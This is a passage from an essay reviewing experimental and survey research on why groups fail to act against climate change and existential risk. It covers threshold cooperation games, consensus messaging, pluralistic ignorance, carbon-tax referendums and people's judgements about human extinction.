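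A player's best move depends on what she expects the others to do. In one possible case, the account stands at €116 before the last round, each player has about €20 left, and the chance of loss is 90 per cent. A selfish player who expects nobody else to pay should put in the missing €4, because she then keeps €16 for certain instead of a one-in-ten chance of €20. If she expects somebody else to pay, she should keep her money. Hardin's herdsman had a harder problem, because he did better by adding a cow whatever the others did.

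### Knowing how likely the disaster is

Milinski and colleagues tested 30 groups and varied only the chance of loss. The target and the starting money stayed the same, and every player knew the odds.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average left per player if all pay €20 | Average left per player if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
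| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Self-interest predicts most of this pattern. At a 10 per cent risk, a well-informed group does better by paying nothing, so those ten groups did not fail by the standard of informed self-interest. The result partly supports the ignorance explanation, because people who wrongly believe that a 90 per cent risk is only 10 per cent would presumably behave like the 10 per cent groups. Milinski and colleagues therefore recommended convincing people that they are very likely to suffer grave losses. But their experiment varied the real risk, and no player held a false belief about it.

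Knowing about a high risk was also not enough. Half the groups facing a 90 per cent risk missed the target, most of them narrowly, although every member understood the rules and stood to gain from success. Ten groups are too few to measure the success rate well, since five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, published in 2018, reran the 90 per cent game and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. In these groups, poorer players gave up a larger share of their money than richer ones.

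### Not knowing where the threshold is

Players in the 2008 game knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent the disaster. Governments seldom know how much action is enough, since nobody can say how much warming would destroy a particular ice sheet. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg, compared uncertainty about the threshold for disaster with uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be.

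Each group had ten students. Each student could put up to ten cheap chips (€0.10 each) and ten expensive chips (€1 each) into a common pool, and every chip in the pool earned each member €0.05. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15 from a separate fund. Players could announce what they intended to give, but the announcements were not binding.

An equal share of 150 chips is ten cheap ones and five expensive ones, which cost €6 in total. If the pool would otherwise hold exactly 150, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but triggers a loss of €15, so she does best to pay if she expects the others to pay. Without a threshold, withholding the chip would save her €1 and lose her only 5 cents, whatever the others did. The known threshold turns a dilemma into a coordination problem, in which players mainly need confidence that the rest will do their part. They can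 still fail, because a player who expects nobody else to pay would waste her money by contributing. Barrett had worked out the same logic for countries in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. If countries know where the threshold is and the disaster is bad enough, a treaty only has to help them coordinate.

Uncertainty about the damage changed little, and groups usually avoided the disaster, as they did when they knew both numbers. The loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but even €10 is more than the €6 a player could save by giving nothing.

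Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. If the pool holds 150, withholding one expensive chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player loses an average of 15 cents from the added risk and 5 cents from the pool, but saves €1. Contributing that chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so they would all gain if they all contributed. Each would take home €30 if the pool reached 200 chips, compared with €16 if nobody contributed.

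The players' values, the average threshold and the average loss were the same across conditions, so the collapse came from a lack of knowledge. This favours the ignorance explanation, but the uncertainty did harm only because ten people were deciding separately. One person deciding for all ten would have filled the pool anyway. Wider concern would also have prevented the collapse, because a player who valued another member's euro at about 45 cents of their own money would have bought the expensive chips.

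Better science might not help gradually, either. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty is below a dividing line and fail when it is above it, and their later experiments strongly supported this. With the costs and losses of the 2012 game, the dividing line is an uncertainty range of about 16 chips. Scientists could narrow the range from 100 chips to 50, then to 25, and a selfish player would still do better to withhold.

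Players cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (2024) cites some studies in which groups did better when they knew the odds of each possible threshold, and others that found no significant difference.

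### When somebody else gets the benefit

Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013), in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, kept the facts fixed and changed who would benefit from the reward. As before, each of six players had €40, and the group had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. This time players always kept the money they had not contributed. A group that reached the target earned a further €45 per member, and a group that missed it had a 90 per cent chance of losing that reward.

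Some groups would receive the reward in cash the next day, and others after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would store carbon and supply timber long after the experiment. *Honour, Shame and Climate Change* (Hauert, 2015) gives the success rates, and *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2013) gives the average payments.

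| Reward | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid per group |
|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 11 | €83 |
| Oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The difference between the two cash conditions could easily be chance, but the drop for the oak trees is too large to be chance. Since every player had the same information about the target and the risk, the result favours the narrow-values explanation. But the players seem to have had weak concern rather than none. A purely selfish player would have paid nothing towards the trees, yet players gave an average of €9.50 each, and Edge's *DELAYED GRATIFICATION HURTS CLIMATE CHANGE COOPERATION* reports that one group got as far as €116.

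The oak condition changed three things at once: the reward came decades later, it went to strangers, and, as the Long Now Foundation pointed out, it was no longer money. A player who cared a lot about future people might have doubted that oaks were a good way to help them and kept her €40 for a better cause. The researchers could have separated these effects by paying the €45 in cash to a stranger the next day.

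Later researchers tried to raise concern without changing the facts. In *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, Hurlstone, Price and colleagues found that players sacrificed more for the future after prompts to think about the legacy they would leave. This is nearly the half of the counterfactual test that changes values, though it may show only that a reminder can briefly strengthen a concern people already had. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) appealed to self-interest instead, using a related game about passing on a shared resource. Players given a 50 per cent chance of inheriting what they left cooperated more, except when they could also hear recordings of people chatting.

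Reputation can have a similar effect. In an earlier experiment that Hauert describes, groups of six from the same class played 12 rounds, choosing in each whether to pay $1 into a pot. The researchers doubled the pot and shared it equally. Contributions were about 50 per cent higher when players knew that everyone would learn after ten rounds who had given least or, in another version, who had given most. Neither version gave players new facts about the pot or a new reason to care about the group.

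### How a few players can defeat a generous majority

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues removed any self-interested reason to conserve. They recruited Americans online and arranged them in successive groups of five, called generations. The first generation had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the five took no more than 50 units between them, the pool refilled for the next generation. If they took more, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

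Although a player lost nothing by emptying the pool, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. The pools still collapsed. Of the 20 pools, 18 went on to a second generation, but only four of those were still full. Two were full in the third generation and none in the fourth.

In another 20 pools, each member voted on how much to take, and everyone received the median (middle) of the five votes. All 20 pools survived to the end of the game. These players had the same facts and the same temptation as players in the other pools, and selfish ones could still vote to take everything.

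If each player has a 68 per cent chance of taking a fair share, the chance that all five do so is only about 15 per cent. The chance that at least three do, which is enough to control the median, is 81 per cent. The rule alone would therefore have saved most pools without making anybody more generous. Voting also raised the share of cooperators to 88 per cent, which brings the chance of a cooperative majority to almost 99 per cent, but the rule would probably have made most of the difference. In a post on the blog Practical Ethics, the researchers left open whether the vote had made people feel more responsible for the future or had reassured those who already did.

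Voting worked less well when players had to take less to conserve the pool. For every 10-unit cut in the sustainable amount, the chance of saving a pool fell by about 15 percentage points. Voting also had to bind everyone. When three members were bound by a vote among themselves and the other two took what they liked, few pools lasted. In simulations based on the players' real decisions, 1.5 per cent of pools survived 15 generations under partial voting, against 84 per cent under full voting. Hauser and colleagues compare partial voting with the Kyoto Protocol. The comparison fits in one respect, since countries inside the treaty met their targets while those outside went on emitting. But no world electorate can outvote a large country, so voting is more promising within a democracy than between states.

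These pools failed because the players lacked an institution. Most players knew the facts and cared enough to act, though the selfish minority fits the narrow-values explanation. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) also found a low success rate in a laboratory version of the game, and letting members of a generation punish one another helped only partly. Bayle (2026) compared generations of one person with generations of three who chose at the same time. Unlike a person deciding alone, people in the same generation could ruin the resource by failing to coordinate, even when individuals cared about the future.

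### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Hauser and colleagues paid participants only 50 cents, plus a bonus of up to $1. They cite evidence from other games that people cooperate about as much when the stakes are ten times higher, but a country deciding whether to close its coal mines faces a far larger sacrifice. The results also exclude the roughly half of recruits who failed the comprehension tests, so they describe only people who understood the problem.

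Behaviour in such games is also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. In *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action from behavior in public goods games?*, Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020) had the same people play an abstract game and decide how much to give towards real cuts in carbon dioxide. The two choices were only weakly linked, though the link was stronger when the game's incentives resembled those of the real decision. Students were more consistent across the two choices than other people, so a literature that relies heavily on students may overstate how well the games predict everyone else's behaviour.

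In all four experiments, a trustworthy researcher explained the danger and nobody funded efforts to dispute it. The games therefore leave out the manufactured doubt that oil companies spread about climate change, and they cannot measure how much of the real failure comes from ignorance. They do show that failure does not require ignorance, since groups failed while knowing every rule. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) let players message one another about their mood and expectations. This helped cooperative players persist when their group fell behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

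Ten rounds in an afternoon may be too few for habits and trust to form. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* analyses two experiments in Spain, from 2018 and 2020, in which groups of six made one decision a day for 28 days. In the 2018 experiment, Szekely and colleagues found that a higher risk of disaster led players to contribute more and strengthened their shared sense that they ought to contribute.

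Living through the damage persuades people less reliably. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes a recent climate game by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti in which even repeated losses did not reliably make groups pay more. Some players held back strategically, which lowered the total. Haldane had expected a world war or two to persuade the majority, but these players often kept their money even after several small disasters.

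## 2012 to 2026: what information and values do to public support for climate action

In the laboratory games, every player knew the rules and the danger. Voters know far less about the climate, and many scientists and campaigners have assumed that this is why they don't demand more climate action. Researchers call this the information deficit model. If it is right, people who know more science should worry more about climate change, and opposing groups should disagree less as their members learn more.

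### Science literacy and polarisation

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, tested both predictions on a representative sample of 1,540 American adults, who rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. Participants answered true-or-false questions about basic science, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 arithmetic problems. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people instantly say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Such problems measure the habit of checking a first impression as well as skill with numbers, so they are relevant to one version of the deficit model, in which people neglect remote dangers because they rely on quick intuition.

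People with higher scores for science literacy and numeracy were slightly less worried. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, so even the larger accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in concern. Cultural outlook mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians, who favour equality and collective provision, rated the risk 7.4 on average. Hierarchical individualists, who respect social rank and dislike interference with business, rated it 3.15. Higher scores went with slightly more worry among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among the individualists (−0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among people with the highest scores, as it was for nuclear power.

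Kahan and colleagues explain this by the social penalty for disagreeing with one's group, as Williams later did in his account of motivated ignorance. Coworkers may avoid an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about climate change, or an English professor in Boston who calls it a hoax. Neither person's opinion noticeably affects the climate, so each is better off agreeing with their colleagues, and people who reason well are better at finding arguments for their group's view.

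The "values" in this survey are views about how society should be organised. The result suggests that these political values can influence what people believe about the facts. It gives little support to the claim that people neglect climate change because their concern is narrow, since a hierarchical individualist may care as much about his grandchildren, or about people in Bangladesh, as an egalitarian does.

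The survey questioned people at only one point in time, so it can't show that learning more science would make anybody more partisan, and the correlations within each group were tiny. The questions also covered general physics and biology, and a person can know about electrons without knowing what carbon dioxide does to the atmosphere. The survey is therefore better evidence against teaching more general science than against teaching people about the climate.

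### Motivated reasoning or different starting points?

An experiment that Kahan and three colleagues published in 2017 seemed to provide stronger evidence. Participants had to interpret a table of data. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The invented data favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with it and 84 per cent of those without. A hasty reader who compares only 223 with 107 concludes that gun control increases crime.

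In the 2017 experiment, people who were good with numbers did better than others when the right answer suited their politics, but lost this advantage when it didn't. They seemed to do the arithmetic only when the hasty answer went against their politics. Many writers took this to mean that intelligence makes political bias worse, which would weaken the hope that education will help.

Later researchers mostly failed to find the effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that reproduced it (in Australia), six that did not, and three that got mixed results. The original researchers had blamed some of the failures on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and his colleagues tested 2,355 Americans from a high-quality national panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was representative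 enough. The test covered gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped by the same amount whether or not the answer suited them.

People were therefore politically biased, but greater ability did not increase the bias. The question is less settled for climate change, because none of the five topics covered it and the successful Australian replication was about climate risk. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, participants judged two made-up studies and favoured the conclusion they already held. Those who were better with numbers treated the two studies more evenly, but the experiment could not determine whether numeracy changed how strongly people's attitudes biased their judgements.

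Even a clear bias towards one's own side may come from prior beliefs about the facts rather than a wish to protect that side. In 2011 physicists in Italy reported particles that seemed to travel faster than light. Most of their colleagues reasonably suspected a mistake, because the result contradicted a great deal of other evidence. The cause turned out to be a badly connected cable. A voter who distrusts a surprising table about gun control may be reasoning in the same way from weaker evidence.

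New information can widen a disagreement between two reasonable people. Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that warming is dangerous, and Bill thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. They read a scientific report that is four times as likely to appear if warming is dangerous as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, Ann should now be 94 per cent sure and Bill 50 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 44. But if Bill believes that scientists would be just as likely to publish the report if warming weren't dangerous, he should stay at 20 per cent, and the gap grows to 74 points. This can happen without either of them resisting evidence to protect an identity. Bill may be wrong about scientists, perhaps because of the doubt that oil companies organised, but his conclusion follows from what he believes about them.

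People who follow science closely read more such reports, so this process could produce the pattern that Kahan and colleagues found without any motivated reasoning. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to measure what people believed beforehand. When Stagnaro and colleagues did so, the effect of political identity fell only from 9 points to 8. Motivated reasoning therefore probably plays some part, unless their measure missed some of what people believed.

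The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If Bill only distrusts the source, a message from someone he trusts should move him towards Ann's view. If he is defending his side, even that message might leave him unmoved or push him further away.

### Telling people what scientists think

At least 97 per cent of peer-reviewed climate research supports the view that humans are changing the climate, but the public tends to guess a lower figure. An experimenter can correct this mistake in one sentence, which makes it a convenient test of the deficit model. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested such a correction on 10,527 people. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither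 statement.

Before reading anything, participants guessed on average that 85 per cent of scientists agreed. The table compares people who read the 97 per cent message with the control group. The last column shows each effect as the share of the control group that would score below the average reader of the message if answers followed a bell curve, so 50 per cent would mean no effect.

| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | Control group below the average reader |
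|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected the belief it addressed, but its effect weakened with each step towards action. The evidence slightly favoured no effect on support for public action. Adding the 88 per cent figure did not help, perhaps because participants' average guess was already 84 per cent. Some American experiments have found that such messages raise policy support, but an earlier pooled analysis of messaging experiments also found no effect on policy support.

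The message did not backfire among right-leaning people or those who distrusted climate scientists. As groups, they corrected their estimates more than others did, because they had started further from the truth. This counts against the strongest claims about motivated reasoning. But among people who started with the same estimate, such as 75 per cent, those on the left tended to move further than those on the right. Political loyalty or lower trust in scientists could explain that difference.

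Deficit theorists can fairly object that the participants received little information. Someone can learn that scientists agree about the cause of warming without learning how bad it will be or what would stop it. The participants, many of them recruited through social media, were also unusually well educated. Over two-thirds had a degree, and most probably accepted the main point already. The experiment shows that one common mistake is easy to correct and that correcting it achieves little by itself, but it doesn't test what a full understanding of the danger would do.

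### Eleven attempts to change beliefs, votes and effort

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven short exercises that experts had proposed. Some gave people facts, such as the scientific consensus. Others were meant to make the danger feel closer, frighten people or strengthen their concern for later generations. The researchers assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of the exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The experiment ran from July 2022 to July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data.

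A different exercise worked best for each outcome. Making climate change feel closer in place and time raised belief in it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies, such as carbon taxes, by 2.6 points. Stirring up negative emotions increased people's willingness to share a climate fact on social media by 12.1 per cent, by far the largest effect, although sharing takes almost no effort.

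The researchers measured effort with a tedious task. Participants could search pages of numbers for ones with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed, up to eight. None of the eleven exercises made people complete more pages, and several made them complete fewer, including the letter to the future and the exercise that made climate change feel closer.

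The exercises that reduced effort were also the longest, so participants may have run out of patience. After adjusting for the time the exercises took, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that five shorter ones increased tree planting, including the message about scientific consensus and one that corrected people's beliefs about each other. They made this adjustment after seeing the results and treat it as exploratory. The average participant also began with a belief score of about 86 out of 100, which left little room for it to rise.

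The letter is the closest of these exercises to a direct appeal to wider concern. Writing it slightly increased support for climate policy but didn't lead people to do more work, whereas similar prompts in Hurlstone and colleagues' climate game had made players more generous. A few minutes of writing can hardly change people's values much, so this result doesn't show that values don't matter. Still, short appeals to concern did no better than short pieces of information at getting people to do a tedious task.

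Facts about a person's own behaviour are no more effective. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which reports another contest between methods, found that telling people the size of their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although other methods worked better. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote footprint calculators, which the oil company BP first developed.

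### What people would pay, and what they expect of others

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Carbon Brief's *Why global support for climate action is systematically underestimated*, an interview with the researchers responsible for the question, reports that 69 per cent said yes and another 6 per cent would give a smaller amount. 86 per cent thought people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89 per cent wanted their government to do more.

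In 114 of the 125 countries, more than half the respondents were willing to give 1 per cent. The share averaged 62 per cent in the richest fifth of countries and 78 per cent in the poorest fifth, where people have less money to spare but are more threatened by heat. Rich countries would also have to change their way of life more, because they burn more fossil fuel.

Interviewers then asked people to guess what share of their fellow citizens would give 1 per cent. The average guess was 43 per cent, 26 points too low. The average guess was too low in all 125 countries. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a shared mistake about what other people believe or want.

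Pluralistic ignorance complicates the choice between ignorance and narrow values as explanations for inaction. People may understand the danger and care enough to pay, but not know that their neighbours care too. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, 69 would pay for a flood barrier if they expected at least half the village to join them. If everyone thinks only 43 households would pay, nobody pays. If the village council announces the true number at a public meeting, 69 households pay, although nobody's values or beliefs about floods have changed.

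Real people do seem to make their help conditional on other people's. In the 125-country data, someone whose guess about the share of others willing to pay was 10 percentage points higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to pay. In Sweden, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that they had a duty to cut their emissions if other people did the same, according to *Perceptions and underpinnings of climate justice demands*.

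If expectations caused willingness to pay in the worldwide data, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share willing to pay from 69 to about 81 per cent. But willingness could instead shape expectations, because generous people tend to assume that others are generous.

Some of the error may also come from how people estimate shares of any kind. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) note in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* that people generally underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. This can't explain all of the error, because the average guess was too low even in the country where only 30 per cent were willing to pay.

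### What happens when people learn the truth about each other

Geiger and colleagues tested whether correcting such mistakes leads to action. They asked 3,653 adults in 11 countries what share of their fellow citizens believed that humans were at least partly causing climate change. The average guess was too low in every country, with gaps ranging from 7.5 points in Indonesia to 20.8 points in Brazil, where 88 per cent held this belief. Half the participants then saw the real figure for their country from a YouGov poll.

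The correction made people who accepted that humans were changing the climate very slightly more willing to give their opinion to strangers. It had no effect on how much they would change their own lives, how high a priority they wanted the government to give climate change, or whether they thought their country's citizens could prevent the harm together. Participants had not simply ignored the figure, since in a follow-up with 219 Brazilians, those who saw it gave estimates about 11 points higher than those who didn't.

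Earlier American experiments had been more encouraging. In one, people who learned that most Americans were angry about the lack of climate action became more supportive of climate policy. But Geiger and colleagues point out that many such experiments used invented figures, which may have overstated public support and so produced larger effects than accurate figures would.

The new result gives reason to doubt that publicising majority opinion will achieve much, but it doesn't test the village example directly. A Brazilian who learns that her neighbours accept climate science has not learned that they would pay for anything, and she read the figure alone on a screen. A household in the village pays because it knows that the others heard the announcement too, but a private message gives the Brazilian no reason to think that her neighbours have changed their minds about her. Researchers could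 test this by announcing to a whole town real figures on its residents' willingness to pay and then holding a collection.

### Stated willingness and actual votes

People who say they would pay may not do so. In an American test of the 1 per cent question, those who answered yes gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than those who answered no. The answers were therefore linked to behaviour, but giving more than people who answered no is far from giving up 1 per cent of one's income every month. The average guess that 43 per cent of people would pay might even be a reasonable forecast of how many really would, in which case part of the apparent ignorance is realistic doubt that others will do what they say.

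A referendum is a better test in one respect, because the result binds everybody, as the votes did in Hauser's games. A person who will pay only if others do has no reason to vote against a tax that everyone must pay. If about two-thirds of voters were willing to give 1 per cent of their income without a guarantee that others would contribute, carbon taxes should win easily.

Public opposition often defeats carbon taxes and similar charges. In 2016 voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax by 59 per cent to 41, although it would have returned the money through lower sales taxes and payments to poorer workers. In 2018 they rejected a carbon fee that would have paid for clean energy, by 57 per cent to 43, after oil companies spent heavily against it. In France, a planned rise in fuel tax set off the yellow vest protests of late 2018, and the government abandoned it.

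Voters may have had reasons other than indifference for rejecting these taxes. Some environmental groups refused to support the 2016 tax because it raised no money for clean energy. A fuel tax also falls unevenly. A rural driver with an old car may lose much more than 1 per cent of her income while a city dweller loses almost nothing, so someone could sincerely agree to an equal sacrifice and still reject that tax.

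Support also shrinks when survey questions specify a sacrifice. In the Swedish survey, between 76 and 80 per cent of respondents at least partly agreed that rich countries should give poor ones various kinds of aid. Only 31 per cent supported accepting climate refugees, and only 14 per cent would let poor countries skip emissions cuts so that their economies could grow. The American Senate had also objected to exempting poor countries in 1997. Concern for foreigners was common, but for many people it did not extend to the more demanding forms of help.

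Ignorance about a climate policy can matter as much as ignorance about the climate. Canada introduced a charge on fuel in 2019 and returned most of the money to households as a regular payment. The Parliamentary Budget Officer calculated that most households received more than they paid, counting only the charge and the rebate, yet many Canadians believed they were losing money. The Conservative opposition campaigned to abolish the charge, and in 2025 a new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended it for consumers before calling an election. Households that gained money but believed they were losing it had reason to support the charge out of both self-interest and concern for the climate, so better knowledge might have changed their position without any change in their values.

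Voters have been more likely to support climate policies whose costs are less visible. In June 2021 Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the limit on fuel charges and taxed air tickets. Two years later 59 per cent approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and subsidised new heating systems, without new taxes. In 2024 voters in Washington State, who had twice refused to put a price on carbon, voted by about 62 per cent to keep a system of tradable pollution permits that their legislature had created three years earlier. By then revenue from the permits was funding buses, ferries and other visible projects.

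## 2013 to 2026: how people judge human extinction and why researchers think it is neglected

Unlike the harm covered by climate surveys, which people have already begun to see, human extinction has never happened. Researchers who study existential risk think this is one of several reasons why societies spend so little on preventing it. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) noted that the international body that supports the ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of 1.4 million dollars, less than it costs to run an average McDonald's restaurant. He also estimated that humanity spends more on ice cream than on making sure its own technologies don't destroy it.

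### Bostrom's and Ord's explanations

Bostrom began his list of obstacles with researchers. A search of academic papers in 2012 found far less work on human extinction than on many less important topics. The subject crosses disciplines and no standard method fits it, so he feared that new money would go to smaller risks that scholars already know how to study. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and former economics professor, likewise said in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that economists are good at small changes and at risks they can price, but less comfortable with enormous events of uncertain probability.

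Ord drew his explanations from economics, politics, psychology and history. His economic explanation is the public-good problem that Bostrom also described. Britain has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so a British government that cares only about its citizens counts about a hundredth of the benefit of reducing existential risk. The share is about a twentieth for the United States and about a fifth for China. Such governments also count only their own share of the harm, so they have too little reason to avoid creating new risks.

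Small groups campaign hard for policies that benefit them a great deal, but the benefits of preventing extinction are spread so widely that no group campaigns for it. Politicians also focus on the next few years because of elections and the news. When Ord raised the subject with senior politicians and officials, he found that they were sincerely worried but felt that dealing with it was beyond their level of responsibility.

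His psychological explanation is that people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, and that their feelings barely respond to the size of a disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had made an early case for this kind of explanation in a 2008 essay on cognitive biases. The historical explanation is that humanity acquired the power to destroy itself only in the mid-twentieth century, long after most of its institutions took shape.

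| Explanation | Kind of cause |
|---|---|
| Nobody can recall an example | Factual ignorance |
| The risks and the concepts are new | Mostly factual ignorance |
| No standard research method fits | Technical ignorance |
| Each country gets a fraction of the benefit | Collective-action problem |
| Future people can't pay for protection | Values, or missing institutions |
| Politicians look to the next election | Incentives, and whatever voters reward |
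| Moral lethargy | Weak motivation |
| Feelings don't grow with the death toll | Disputed |

Future people's inability to pay for their protection is hard to classify because no treaty can include the unborn. The living would have to protect them without payment, and whether they do depends largely on how much they care about future people. Short-termism is also hard to classify, because a politician who ignores distant dangers may be responding to voters who don't know about them or to voters who don't care. There is evidence that voters reward disaster relief more than preparation.

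The novelty of existential risks explains less of their neglect than it seems to. Ord himself points out in *The Precipice* that the fear of nuclear war spread "from the elite to the grass roots" during the Cold War and faded at its end. The public therefore took a completely new kind of danger seriously and became less concerned when the danger diminished.

Ord also offered a version of the ignorance explanation that surveys can test. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid with more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity later this century, nobody would need to debate whether to build a defence, and the threat would become the world's top priority. He concluded that people are indifferent mainly because they don't yet believe in the dangers, and only rarely because they doubt that extinction would matter.

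### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit had suspected in 1984 that most people also underestimate what is at stake. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater. He thought the difference between the last two was far greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years.

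In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students a version of this question. They replaced peace with "no catastrophe" and lowered the middle death toll to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent of people dying, or between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

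Parfit had predicted the public's answer correctly. Only 23 per cent of the British participants, 19 per cent of the Americans and 37 per cent of the students found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read altered versions:

| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
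| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues used the zebra and sterility scenarios to make the immediate suffering less prominent. Both seemed to make it easier for people to think about the future, although the American result for sterility could be due to chance. In the reminder scenario, people were told that humanity could recover from a catastrophe that killed many people and go on to have a long future, but that there would be no future if everyone died. In the utopia scenario, humanity would reach a future without war, crime or depression even after losing 80 per cent of its people.

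### Why the reminder is awkward for the values explanation

The majority's answer to the original question makes sense if only present lives count. With 8 billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills 1.6 billion, so by that count the first step is worse. A defender of the narrow-values explanation can say that most people answer this way because they care only about people who already exist.

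But that can't be the whole explanation, because the reminder doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Random assignment gave the groups roughly the same values, and the reminder described what would happen without claiming that future people matter. Many participants must therefore have cared about the future already but failed to consider it, or assumed that losing 80 per cent of humanity would end civilisation anyway.

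If the prompts pushed nobody in the opposite direction, about 23 per cent of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, 27 per cent needed the reminder, 27 per cent needed the promise of a utopia, and 23 per cent were unmoved even by that. The American shares were 19, 21, 27 and 33 per cent. On the same assumption, narrow concern for the living is the most likely explanation only for the last group in each country, and even some of them may not have believed in the utopia.

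The people who needed a utopia seem to value the future only if it is good, so their answer depends partly on how good they expect it to be. Schubert and colleagues separately surveyed 183 Americans, most of whom thought extinction would be bad. On average, respondents expected the future to be about as good as the present. The better they expected it to be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51). An optimist and a pessimist with the same values could therefore disagree about how much humanity should sacrifice to survive.

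The reminder's effect is stronger evidence against the values explanation than for the ignorance explanation. Everybody knows that an extinct species has no future, so the reminder taught participants little, and "inattention" is a better word than "ignorance" for what it corrected. The instruction to remember the long-term consequences may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. More encouragingly, people who did well on problems like the bat and ball were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad in every version. Bostrom had expected most of the world's people to favour reducing existential risk after careful deliberation. This result points the same way, though the problems measured how reflective people were, not how deliberation changed their views.

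Schubert and colleagues also surveyed 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause, most of whom probably already knew the philosophical arguments. Of the 28 who answered the original question, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that such people may be motivated by this judgement, but they may equally have adopted it after joining the movement.

It is also doubtful that this judgement explains much of the neglect. Quist's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* quotes the journalist Bryan Walsh's observation that people alive today would be the first victims of almost every existential risk except climate change. Someone who cares only about the 8 billion people now living still has a strong reason to prevent extinction. Narrow concern might explain why a government prepares for a pandemic that would kill most people and ignores one that would kill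 everyone, but it doesn't explain why it would neglect both.

### Psychic numbing

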